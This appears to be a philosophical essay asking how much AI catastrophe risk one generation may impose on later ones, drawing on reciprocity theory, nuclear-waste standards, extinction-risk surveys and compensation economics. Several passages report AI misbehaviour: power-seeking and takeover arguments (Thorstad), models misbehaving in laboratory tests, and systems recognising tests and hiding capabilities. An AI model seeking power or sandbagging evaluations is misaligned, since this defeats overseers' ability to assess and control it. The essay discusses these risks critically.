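Suppose a physicist predicts a new particle and dies in 2060, and an experiment detects it in 2150. The experimenters give her recognition, and perhaps a use for her theory, but they don't make the theory true. If the particle exists, it existed all along, and her theory would have been just as true if humanity had died out in 2100, so the experimenters do nothing for her if she only wanted to be right.

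They may also have hoped to prove her wrong. If they look in the right place and find no particle, her life's work has failed, but they have not mistreated her, because she put forward the theory for others to test. Successors therefore do not need to justify to her the risk that they will refute an honest mistake, and that risk could not entitle her generation to endanger them.

If AI systems made the discovery after the last humans had died, that probably wouldn't be enough for her. Scheffler thinks a new species of nonhuman persons that took our place might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts that most people would think this as good as human survival. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI that carried on human science would give people what they wanted from posterity.

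Suppose a couple spend their lives restoring a village church. A century later, the villagers no longer believe in God and convert it into flats. The couple may have lost something, if the dead can lose anything, but the villagers are entitled to live by their own beliefs. Sometimes successors ought to abandon a project. If a slave owner hoped his family would always own the people he enslaved, his heirs were right to free them, even if this harmed his interests.

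Scheffler accepts that later people's values will change in ways we can't predict and sometimes wouldn't welcome. He thinks humanity's survival matters to us anyway, so even the villagers who sold the pews gave the couple part of what they wanted. This is a reason to distinguish the benefit of having successors from that of having successors who agree with us. It also counts against treating safety as something later generations earn by continuing our work. If they had to earn it that way, the villagers who kept the church would have a stronger claim to protection from an AI catastrophe than those who converted it, which is absurd.

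### A reason to protect posterity, but no permission to endanger it

If Scheffler is right, a cancer researcher has a selfish reason to want AI developers to guard against catastrophe, even one in 2200. Her reason doesn't depend on which people will be alive then, so it avoids the non-identity problem. As Meijers and Wolters note, it also holds whether or not anyone solves the puzzles of population ethics.

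Greaves thinks it would be somewhat grotesque to give this reason much weight, because the researcher would be protecting the happiness, and perhaps the existence, of quadrillions of people so that she can feel better about her job. Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing new, since we must either already love humanity or recognise that future people matter in their own right.

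A prudential reason is also easy to outweigh. A dying man who might gain centuries from new medicine could reasonably prefer an early launch of superintelligence, even if it made his life's work more likely to fail. Someone who lives only for good food and wine may have no such reason at all. Neither person would be mistaken about their own interests, but people in 2200 would be in as much danger from them as from anyone else.

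Meijers and Wolters suggest that this dependence could support a moral duty. If justice requires us to protect other people's ability to pursue their own idea of a good life, and many lives are worthwhile only if humanity has a future, we may owe it to our contemporaries to protect future generations. The cancer researcher could then complain that a developer's gamble threatens the value of her work. The developer can't answer that she owes her existence to his decision, because she is already alive. But he would owe this duty to her, and she could release him from it. If everyone alive did the same, the duty would disappear, and a person born in 2200 could not appeal to it, so that person's claim has to rest on what might happen to them. The separate argument that we owe the dead a future also gives that person no claim of their own.

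Our dependence on later generations to continue our projects doesn't permit us to endanger them either. A fisherman's creditor may ask to be repaid, but he may not gamble with the fisherman's life, and if the fisherman drowns, the creditor may never get his money. If AI kills everyone in 2040, nobody will finish the cancer research, test the physicist's theory or look after the church. The more likely extinction is, the less repayment we can expect, so a developer can't offset the danger by pointing to what later people will do for us. Lesser catastrophes would also reduce repayment. After a collapse, survivors might have to grow food instead of running laboratories, and people who had permanently lost control to AI might still care about our projects but have no power to continue them.

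## Is it enough to pass on no more risk than we inherited?

People born in 2200 can do little for the people who endanger them now, but a fair exchange might not have to be with them. Everyone alive today inherited vaccines, farmland, languages and courts from people who are now dead. Under indirect reciprocity, we would return the benefit by leaving our successors as much as we received. The matching rule for risk would be to pass on no more than we inherited.

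### Repaying predecessors through successors

In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) measures this debt in capital, which includes institutions, technology, culture and the natural environment. Each generation owes the next at least as much capital as it inherited.

Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, calls this *descending* reciprocity, because the benefits go from older people to younger ones, and compares it with two other models. In *ascending* reciprocity, each generation supports its elders and expects its children to do the same for it, as when workers' contributions pay today's pensions. In *double* reciprocity, two generations repay each other directly. For example, parents pay for their children's schooling, and the children later pay for their parents' care. Both of these models need people who are alive at the same time,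 so only the descending model could cover posterity.

### Does an unrequested gift create a debt?

The British political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that receiving a gift obliges someone to give to others. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) discusses his example of a stranger who gives someone a toffee apple. Enjoying it hardly obliges her to buy one for a different stranger. People who inherit electricity and antibiotics have even less choice than she did, because they are born into a world that already has them.

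Gosseries answers that a generation that takes its inheritance and leaves nothing is like a passenger who rides a train without a ticket, because it benefits from the sacrifices of every earlier generation and makes none itself. This reply is stronger when earlier generations did make sacrifices. If ten generations of villagers each replanted the trees they felled, the eleventh would be cheating by cutting down the whole wood and selling it. But much of what we inherited took no sacrifice. Victorian investors, for example, built railways to make money, and our benefit was a by-product.

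Gosseries sees other problems. If our debt is to the dead, a government that protects the future for this reason has to assume that we can owe the dead something, which many citizens don't believe. The theory also can't explain why the first generation of humans, who inherited nothing, shouldn't have used everything up. Every generation is in the same position with regard to its own inventions. Nobody left us advanced AI, so it is hard to see how a debt to our predecessors could settle how carefully we must build it. Finally, most people think justice requires us to care for someone born with severe disabilities, even if she will never give back as much as she receives. If her claim doesn't depend on reciprocity, the claim of a person born in 2200 may not depend on it either.

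The philosopher Matthias Fritsch offers a possible answer to Barry. In *Responses to Critics of Taking Turns with the Earth*, Fritsch (2020) argues that a generation can own or give things only because of what it inherited, whereas the woman with the toffee apple had a life and money of her own before the stranger came along. Since the inheritance comes from the earth as well as from ancestors, no generation can make it fully its own, and each must leave some of it for the future. Fritsch draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's study of the Maori *hau*, a spirit within a gift that connects its recipient to the land and to ancestors.

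Fritsch calls this *asymmetrical reciprocity*: A gives to B, and B gives "back" to C. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, he adds that B should care about C's well-being for C's own sake. Otherwise B could treat C merely as a means of settling a debt. In *Taking Turns with the Earth*, he prefers the idea of taking turns for things that can't be divided, such as nature. Safety from extinction seems to be one of these things, since no generation can use up its own portion and leave the rest intact. Fritsch gives us a reason not to treat the world as ours to gamble with, but he doesn't say how much danger a generation may leave behind.

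### From capital to risk

Philip Blake, a Dene elder whom Fritsch quotes, said that his people's greatest wish was to pass on the land as their fathers had given it to them. The same idea gives an *inheritance rule* for risk, under which a generation may pass on no more risk of catastrophe than it inherited.

Gosseries compares this kind of rule to notices in a mountain hut that hikers use one after another. A notice could require hikers to leave the hut as clean as they found it, as clean as they would have liked to find it, or simply clean. If the hut is spotless when they arrive, all three notices require the same thing. If the last party left it filthy, hikers who obey the first notice may leave it filthy too. The inheritance rule is like the first notice, so it works well only if earlier generations were careful.

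The rule also needs to cover all the risk that our acts create for later people, no matter when the harm occurs. Cormack discusses what the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls "time bombs", which harm distant generations and may spare those in between. If each generation had to satisfy only the next one, we would be allowed to deploy an AI system that would run perfectly for 150 years and then cause a famine.

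If the population doubles, the same stock of capital gives each person half as much, and Gosseries notes that it is then hard to determine what a generation owes under reciprocity. A larger population doesn't dilute risk in this way. If there is a 1% chance of a worldwide famine, each person faces that 1% chance however many people there are. A generation could therefore pass on the same risk to each person and still double the expected number of deaths.

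### How nuclear regulators protect future people

A rule close to the inheritance rule already governs radioactive waste. *The Principles of Radioactive Waste Management*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted in 1995, includes the principle that the predicted effects of waste on the health of future generations must be no greater than the levels acceptable today. A 1997 treaty, the Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, commits its members to strive for much the same thing.

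To apply the principle, engineers imagine someone living near a buried repository in the distant future, perhaps drinking from a well and growing vegetables. They model how the containers will corrode and how groundwater will carry radioactive material to the surface, and calculate the dose this person would receive. Under the IAEA's 2011 requirements, the repository should expose her, through natural processes, to no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year, or to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. This is lower than the limit of 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public from all planned sources, because she may be exposed to other sources too. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural radiation.

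Regulators sometimes protect distant generations less than nearer ones. For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2008 limited the public's radiation dose to 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year from then until one million years. The higher limit is still one that regulators accept for the public today.

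The IAEA principle requires only that we not expose later people to more risk than we would accept ourselves. The inheritance rule instead compares the risk we leave with the risk we received. People in 1900 left us no spent nuclear fuel, so burying any of it breaks the inheritance rule unless we reduce some other danger to make up for it. The IAEA principle permits the burial if the risk is low enough. It also avoids Barry's objection, because it doesn't depend on a debt.

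A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a century. To meet the same standard, AI developers would have to show that AI exposes each later person to no more than this risk, but they have no equivalent of the engineers' models of rock and groundwater.

The principle also depends on how much risk people accept today. If everyone alive accepted a 10% chance of dying from AI in the hope of living for centuries, the principle would seem to let them impose a 10% chance on people born in 2200, who might get much less in return. Regulators avoid this problem with radiation because their limits for the public are already strict.

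### How much danger did we inherit?

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers have threatened every generation, and humanity's long survival lets us estimate an upper limit on the chance that they will wipe us out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction each year is *p*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *p*) to the power of 200,000.

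If *p* were 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, which would have given us about a 10% chance. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, and using that longer record lowers the limit to about 1 in 8,700 per century. Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so our survival might make the world seem safer than it is. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this bias was unlikely to change their result, and the result also fits the extinction rates of other mammals.

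This method is almost useless for nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and even if they had a 1 in 36 chance of ending humanity each year, we would have had a 10% chance of surviving until now. We therefore have to rely on people's judgement. In *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, Placani and Broadhead distinguish probability as a frequency, such as the share of men over 60 who have diabetes, from probability as a person's degree of belief. Figures for nuclear war and AI are degrees of belief, so well-informed people can give very different figures.

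In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. He estimated the chance of one over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from all natural dangers together and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters tried to persuade one another of their forecasts. The median nuclear expert gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.074%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. In a 2024 survey, the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at about 5% and the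 median superforecaster at 1%.

### How much danger does AI add?

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over a century, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they are estimates of different things.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen, so the answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording.

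A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years, in three rounds that let them revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts' average probability of such a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so individual answers could vary much more. With practical safeguards, the probability fell but stayed above 10%.

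Humanity would easily survive a loss of $100 billion, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures measure expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

| Danger | Who made the estimate | Outcome and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2019 | Extinction in any century | Probably below 1 in 870 |
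| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% |
| AI | Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
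| AI | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no end date | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI, dangerous capabilities only | Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar, by late 2030 | 21.5% |

Some people who build AI give higher figures than these panels do. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei put the risk of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10% to 25%.

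By contrast, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts one of the main arguments for high estimates. It says that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will tend to seek it, and some will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful to him, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders therefore have to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would disempower humanity to get what they want. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

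He also tests a well-known example in which an AI system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to experiment on them. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is only weak evidence, because a model that describes good behaviour may still behave badly when it has a task to finish, as some did in the laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe. But misbehaving in a test is far from taking over the world, so these tests don't refute Thorstad's main point. His criticism also concerns only AI that seeks power, and people could still cause a catastrophe by misusing AI or relying on it too much.

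On the tournament's figures, AI breaks the inheritance rule whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. Both groups think AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, so even abolishing nuclear weapons would not offset the risk from AI. On the experts' figures, abolition would remove 0.55 percentage points of risk, but they expect AI to add 3. On the superforecasters' figures, it would remove 0.074 points, but they expect AI to add 0.38. Eliminating all natural extinction risk would offset only about another 0.01 points, on Ord's estimate. We could also reduce other inherited dangers, such as engineered diseases, but we would have to reduce them a great deal to make up the difference.

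These forecasts don't quite measure the risk to posterity, because an extinction before 2100 would leave no posterity to endanger. To apply the rule, we would need the chance that people are born into a collapse or a permanent loss of control, or die in a later extinction, and none of these surveys isolates it.

### How much risk would be tolerable?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save his passengers five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If the chance were 1 in 10³⁰, refusing would be silly, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. There must be a limit somewhere between these figures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit, when applied to AI, a person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. If the risk of extinction were lower than that, he would not halt AI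 development, since other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them.

Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he puts the current risk well above 10% and thinks it is far too high. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it is much higher than the tournament's medians. He is more persuasive when he says that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, though he doubts they can do so at present. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and a system that can recognise a test may hide what it can do.

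Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future people who Bostrom thinks could live on Earth, the same risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. Häggström thinks it is unnecessary to bring in future people when AI might kill people who are already alive.

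The first nuclear test, the Manhattan Project's Trinity test of July 1945, is a precedent for this kind of decision. Beforehand, some of the project's physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and they had no satisfactory experimental evidence. Häggström concludes that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe.

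William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, draws a different lesson in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He thinks the calculations had ruled out the danger beyond reasonable doubt, and he could imagine accepting the test on that basis. With weaker evidence he would have opposed it, and he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. The report dates from 1946, so its last sentence may not reflect what the physicists believed on the morning of the test, which makes it hard to decide between the two accounts.

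The physicists could calculate the danger from a theory, but Saunders thinks this is probably impossible for AI. Developers will therefore have to weigh uncertain risks against uncertain benefits. He suggests that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the risks, to allow for mistakes, and that independent people should check the argument. Häggström sees an uncomfortable similarity between the physicists' report and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, said more research was needed, and released it.

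### What if every generation obeys the rule?

A generation that passes on exactly as much risk as it inherited satisfies the inheritance rule, but humanity may still not last long. If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Centuries until survival is no better than even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | About 6,900 |
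| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 690 |
| 3% | 74% | About 23 |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | About 7 |
| 1 in 6 | 16% | About 4 |

In 2020, Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He did not expect the risk to stay that high, and he warned that humanity could not survive for long if it did. If each generation inherited that risk and passed it on unchanged, they would all be following the rule, but humanity would probably be gone after four centuries. Following the rule would protect people very well if the inherited risk were a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century.

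Uncertainty about the risk makes long-term survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose we think the risk per century is equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 8.3%, and a constant risk at that level would give humanity a 42% chance of surviving ten centuries. But the true chance is either 16% or 99.9%, which averages 58%. The average is higher because the risk may turn out to be low, which doesn't help anyone if the risk is in fact high.

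### Does a reckless generation raise the limit for the next?

Suppose one generation inherits a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century and recklessly raises it to 1 in 100. That generation breaks the rule against passing on more risk than it inherited, but its children can leave the risk at 1 in 100 without breaking the rule. Their limit is a hundred times as high as their parents' was, just because their parents behaved badly. The rule is stricter for the children of a careful generation. If we abolished nuclear weapons at great expense, our children would have to keep the risk at the new, lower level.

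If repayment means giving our successors the equivalent of what we received, a generation that inherited a more dangerous world owes them less safety. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, argue that people have reason to keep cooperating across generations if they can expect reasonably just conditions in return, and that climate change and ageing populations are undermining that expectation. A generation that inherits a much higher risk of catastrophe may similarly wonder why it should make sacrifices that its parents didn't make.

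Setting the limit at the natural level of risk, before anyone had built a dangerous technology, would require the children of the reckless generation to undo damage they didn't cause, possibly through sacrifices that none of their predecessors made. It seems fairer to treat reducing inherited risk separately from adding new risk. The children may not have to remove all the risk they inherited, but their parents' recklessness doesn't entitle them to add any. We should measure what they add against the background risk, which is the risk their successors would face without the new technology. If AI adds one percentage point to that, developers have to justify all of it, however dangerous nuclear weapons had already made the world.

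A limit based on inheritance also depends on when one generation's turn ends, but people are born all the time, so there is no clear date. A company could compare each new model with its previous one and call the extra risk negligible every time. Häggström makes a similar point about Aaronson's 2%. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's models too. If each release had a separate 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

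### A danger that passes and a danger that stays

The inheritance rule restricts the risk a generation leaves behind. Any risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was over within seconds, so people born afterwards inherited none of it. Read literally, the rule would therefore have allowed the test even if the physicists had thought ignition was 50% likely.

Some people hope that AI will be dangerous in a similar way, with one risky transition followed by a safer world. To compare a one-time risk with a recurring one, we must choose a period and calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without AI is 1% per century. Suppose also that developing AI carries a one-time 10% risk of a permanent loss of control but, if it goes well, lowers the risk to 0.1% per century. After *n* centuries, the chance of having avoided catastrophe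 is 0.99ⁿ without AI and 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ with it.

| Time from now | Catastrophe avoided without AI | Catastrophe avoided with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 98% | 90% |
| 10 centuries | 90% | 89% |
| 20 centuries | 82% | 88% |

In this example, AI lowers the overall chance of a catastrophe only after nearly twelve centuries. People born in 2200 would be much more likely to live without control over their own future, and the people AI made safer would be born after about 3190. We can't tell from the inheritance rule whether this is fair, because the rule treats all future people as one group. Someone born in 2200 could reasonably complain that developers had put her at risk for the sake of people a thousand years later, unless she gained enough from AI in other ways.

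The delay depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without AI. If the only other risk were a natural one of 1 in 10,000 per century, even an AI that eliminated it would take about 105,000 years to make up for a 10% transition risk. At 1 in 1,000, Ord's figure for nuclear war, it would take about 10,500 years. Aaronson's hope that AI will save us from other dangers is therefore a good reason to accept a large risk only if those dangers are large and AI would reduce them.

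The danger from AI also has to end after the transition. If companies keep releasing stronger systems, each with a new chance of failure, AI adds a recurring risk. In the example, if that risk were 1% per century, the total risk after the transition would be slightly higher than without AI, and the 10% gamble would never reduce overall risk.

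## Can inheritance and spending on safety compensate future people for the risk?

A generation that passes on more risk than it inherited might still leave its successors better off in other ways. AI could expose people born in 2200 to a new danger but also give them cures, wealth and knowledge they would not otherwise have had. On the fair-share version of the test, such benefits can justify a one-way risk, provided they are large enough and reach the people in danger.

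A chemical company with a leaky tank could give its neighbours free electricity, promise to pay their medical bills if they fall ill, or buy a better tank. The electricity compensates them in advance for being exposed to the risk, and the promise covers harm afterwards. A better tank makes harm less likely but does not compensate them for the remaining risk.

### Paying for the risk or for the harm

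McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* holds that people may impose some risks on a person only with her consent, and others without it. His dissertation, *Morality and Risk*, adds that someone who permissibly imposes a risk may still owe compensation for it.

Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, explain two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose a man exposes a woman to a one in ten chance of losing $100. He could pay her $10 at once, which McCarthy calls a *direct payment*, or guarantee her $100 if the loss occurs, under what McCarthy calls the *natural lottery* rule. Either way, her prospects are as good as they were before he exposed her to the risk. Even if she never loses anything, the guarantee has compensated her, because she had it for as long as she was at risk.

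The natural lottery rule is close to what courts already do, and it is easier to apply because a court needs to know only who injured whom, not how large each risk was. But it fails when nobody can repair the harm. In a case that Handfield and Pisciotta take from McCarthy, scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits until she is dying, no sum will compensate her. Yet before the accident she might have accepted such a small risk for a modest payment, so it is better to pay her for the risk straight away.

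Compensation for an AI catastrophe would have to come before the catastrophe, though not necessarily in 2026. A promise to compensate the victims of a worldwide famine afterwards is worthless if the company that made it no longer exists and nobody has grain to sell. Someone born in 2200 who dies in a catastrophe at 30 could already have been compensated with thirty years of better health.

### Should those who profit from a risk pay for it?

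The American legal scholar Gregory Keating thinks accident law should divide the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000), he asks what terms free and equal people would agree on. They all want to be safe, but they also want some freedom to endanger others, since they could do very little without it. He argues that those who benefit from a risky activity should also bear its burdens, ideally in proportion to how much they benefit, so it is unfair for a business to keep the profits and leave strangers with the injuries.

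Keating therefore favours *strict liability*, which makes an injurer pay even if he was careful. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) applies this rule to businesses, whose accidents are a predictable by-product of what they do. For example, a few of a bottling plant's bottles will burst and injure people even if it takes every reasonable precaution. If the plant compensates those people and raises its prices slightly, everyone who enjoys the drinks shares the cost, and no one bears a ruinous loss alone.

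By the same reasoning, AI companies, their investors and their customers should pay for the danger to future people, because they receive much of the benefit. But Keating's argument applies where a business can spread the cost of accidents among those who benefit. Bottles burst often enough that a company can predict the yearly cost, and most of the customers who share it are unhurt. A worldwide collapse might happen once or never, and it would leave few people able to share the cost. We can use his principle to decide who should pay for the danger, but they would have to pay before the catastrophe.

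### How large must the inheritance be?

Suppose a person born in 2200 would have welfare *W* without AI. With AI, there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe that leaves her with nothing, but otherwise an inheritance raises her welfare to *W′*. Her expected welfare is the same as before if

(1 − *r*)*W′* = *W*,

so the inheritance must raise her welfare in the good outcome by a fraction *r*/(1 − *r*). A 10% risk requires an increase of about 11%, and a 50% risk requires an increase of 100%. The increase rises faster than the risk because the inheritance has to make up for a larger chance of loss and is also less likely to arrive. In the earlier example, a gain of five healthy years just made up for a 10% chance of losing 45, because five is a ninth of 45.

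If a collapse would leave her with a fraction *k* of her welfare, the increase needed is *r*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *r*). A 10% risk of losing half her welfare therefore requires an increase of about 5.6%.

These figures are minimums. Compensation at these levels leaves her no better off on average than if nobody had endangered her, so the developers keep the entire net gain. She would need more compensation to receive a fair share of that gain. She would also need more if she cares about avoiding the worst outcome as well as about her average prospects.

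### Can money raise welfare enough?

An extra thousand dollars matters much less to a billionaire than to a poor family, who may need it for food and medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones explores what this implies for AI. He gives death a value of zero and assumes that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption of about $40,000.

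He then varies γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. If γ is 1, her welfare is 6 + ln *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If γ is 2, her welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7. Both formulas give today's average American a welfare of 6. When γ is 2, no increase in consumption can make up for a risk above 1 in 7, or about 14%, because even a 6 in 7 chance of a welfare of 7 has an expected value of only 6. If γ is 3, the maximum welfare is 6.5 and the limit on risk is about 8%.

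Combining these formulas with the compensation formula gives the consumption that would make up for each risk, for someone who would otherwise live like an average American today.

| Risk of losing everything | Increase in welfare needed | Consumption needed, γ = 1 | Consumption needed, γ = 2 | Consumption needed, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
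| 10% | 11% | 1.9 times | 3 times | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 25% | 4.5 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 100% | About 400 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The choice of γ hardly matters when the risk is 1%, but when it is 10%, compensation is possible only for some values of γ. Jones finds values of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify accepting almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption.

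In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and he asks how many years of use would be best. With γ at 1, the answer is 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, it is best not to use AI at all. Jones made up both annual risks to illustrate the model, so the results are not forecasts.

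His second model has a single risk at the start. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. Using AI is worthwhile if the risk is below 35% when γ is very close to 1, 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even if AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the limit when γ is 2 would be only 7.1%. That is half the 1 in 7 above, because people in this model would grow richer even without AI.

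Ordinary growth has even more effect by 2200. At 2% a year, people born then would consume about 31 times as much as people do now, and with γ at 2 their welfare would already be 6.97 out of a possible 7. Extra wealth from AI could then compensate them for a risk of at most about 0.45%. Unless growth stalls, developers who promise wealth to future people are offering something those people would probably have plenty of anyway.

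Longer life is much better compensation than extra money. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, Jones's limit on acceptable risk with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. In his model, extra years do not lose value as quickly as extra money does, and they are what a fatal catastrophe would take away. In a simpler case, with the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, as the compensation formula implies.

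Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the limit above 90% when AI lengthens lives. But in that version, the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Much of the benefit therefore goes to additional people, and their happiness in 3000 does not compensate someone who starved in 2200.

Other assumptions give much stricter limits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, three times Jones's figure. With an intermediate risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they still find that AI is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

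Both studies examine whether a planner who adds up everyone's welfare should take the risk, but a total doesn't show who bears the losses. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. With γ at 2, wealth could compensate someone with half of today's average consumption for a risk of up to 29%, but could compensate someone with ten times the average for a risk of at most 1.4%. If we set compensation at the lowest sum a person would accept, endangering poor people would cost the least, which is a good reason to require a fair share as well.

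### Can a different benefit replace what was lost?

Goodin (2010) writes in *Theories of compensation* that compensation serves to right what would otherwise be wrongful injuries to people or their property. He contrasts compensation that gives a person new means to pursue her old ends with compensation that helps her pursue different ones. If a careless removal firm destroys a violinist's instrument, it can buy her another so she can go on playing. If it crushes her hand, it might pay for a long cruise, but even if she ends up just as happy, she is no longer a violinist. Goodin thinks the second kind of compensation is inferior because it doesn't put her back where she was.

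AI's benefits could restore some of what future people might lose. Better crops would help people whose farmland had failed, and a new antibiotic would help if an old one stopped working. If people permanently lost control to AI, however, these benefits could make their lives more comfortable but could not restore their self-government.

A person born in 2200 has no earlier life to resume, so compensation can't restore her ends in quite the way a new violin does for a musician who has lost hers. We also don't know which ends she will choose. This favours leaving her things that are useful for almost any life, such as fertile soil, good schools and medical knowledge, and avoiding risks to anything she would need regardless of the ends she chose.

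Goodin also discusses economists who relied on the possibility of the winners from a change compensating the losers. AI might well make the world rich enough for this. But if the winners could pay and don't, the losers are no better off. Someone who appeals to compensation therefore has to say how the benefits will reach the people in danger.

### Who would actually receive the payment?

Nobody can be compensated after extinction, so the people it kills would have to receive their benefits beforehand. If extinction happened in 2040, the people to compensate would be those alive now, and most of them have received nothing from AI that comes close to making up for a serious chance of dying.

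The objection that survivors collect the inheritance while victims get nothing is harder to answer. The formula balances the good outcome against the bad one, but the same person never lives through both. If AI goes badly, people in 2200 will be hungry, and it will be no comfort to them that they would have been rich and safe had it gone well. In *Rawls in Tort Theory*, Zipursky (2004) describes Keating's similar argument that businesses should pay accident victims because other people's savings do not really offset the victims' losses.

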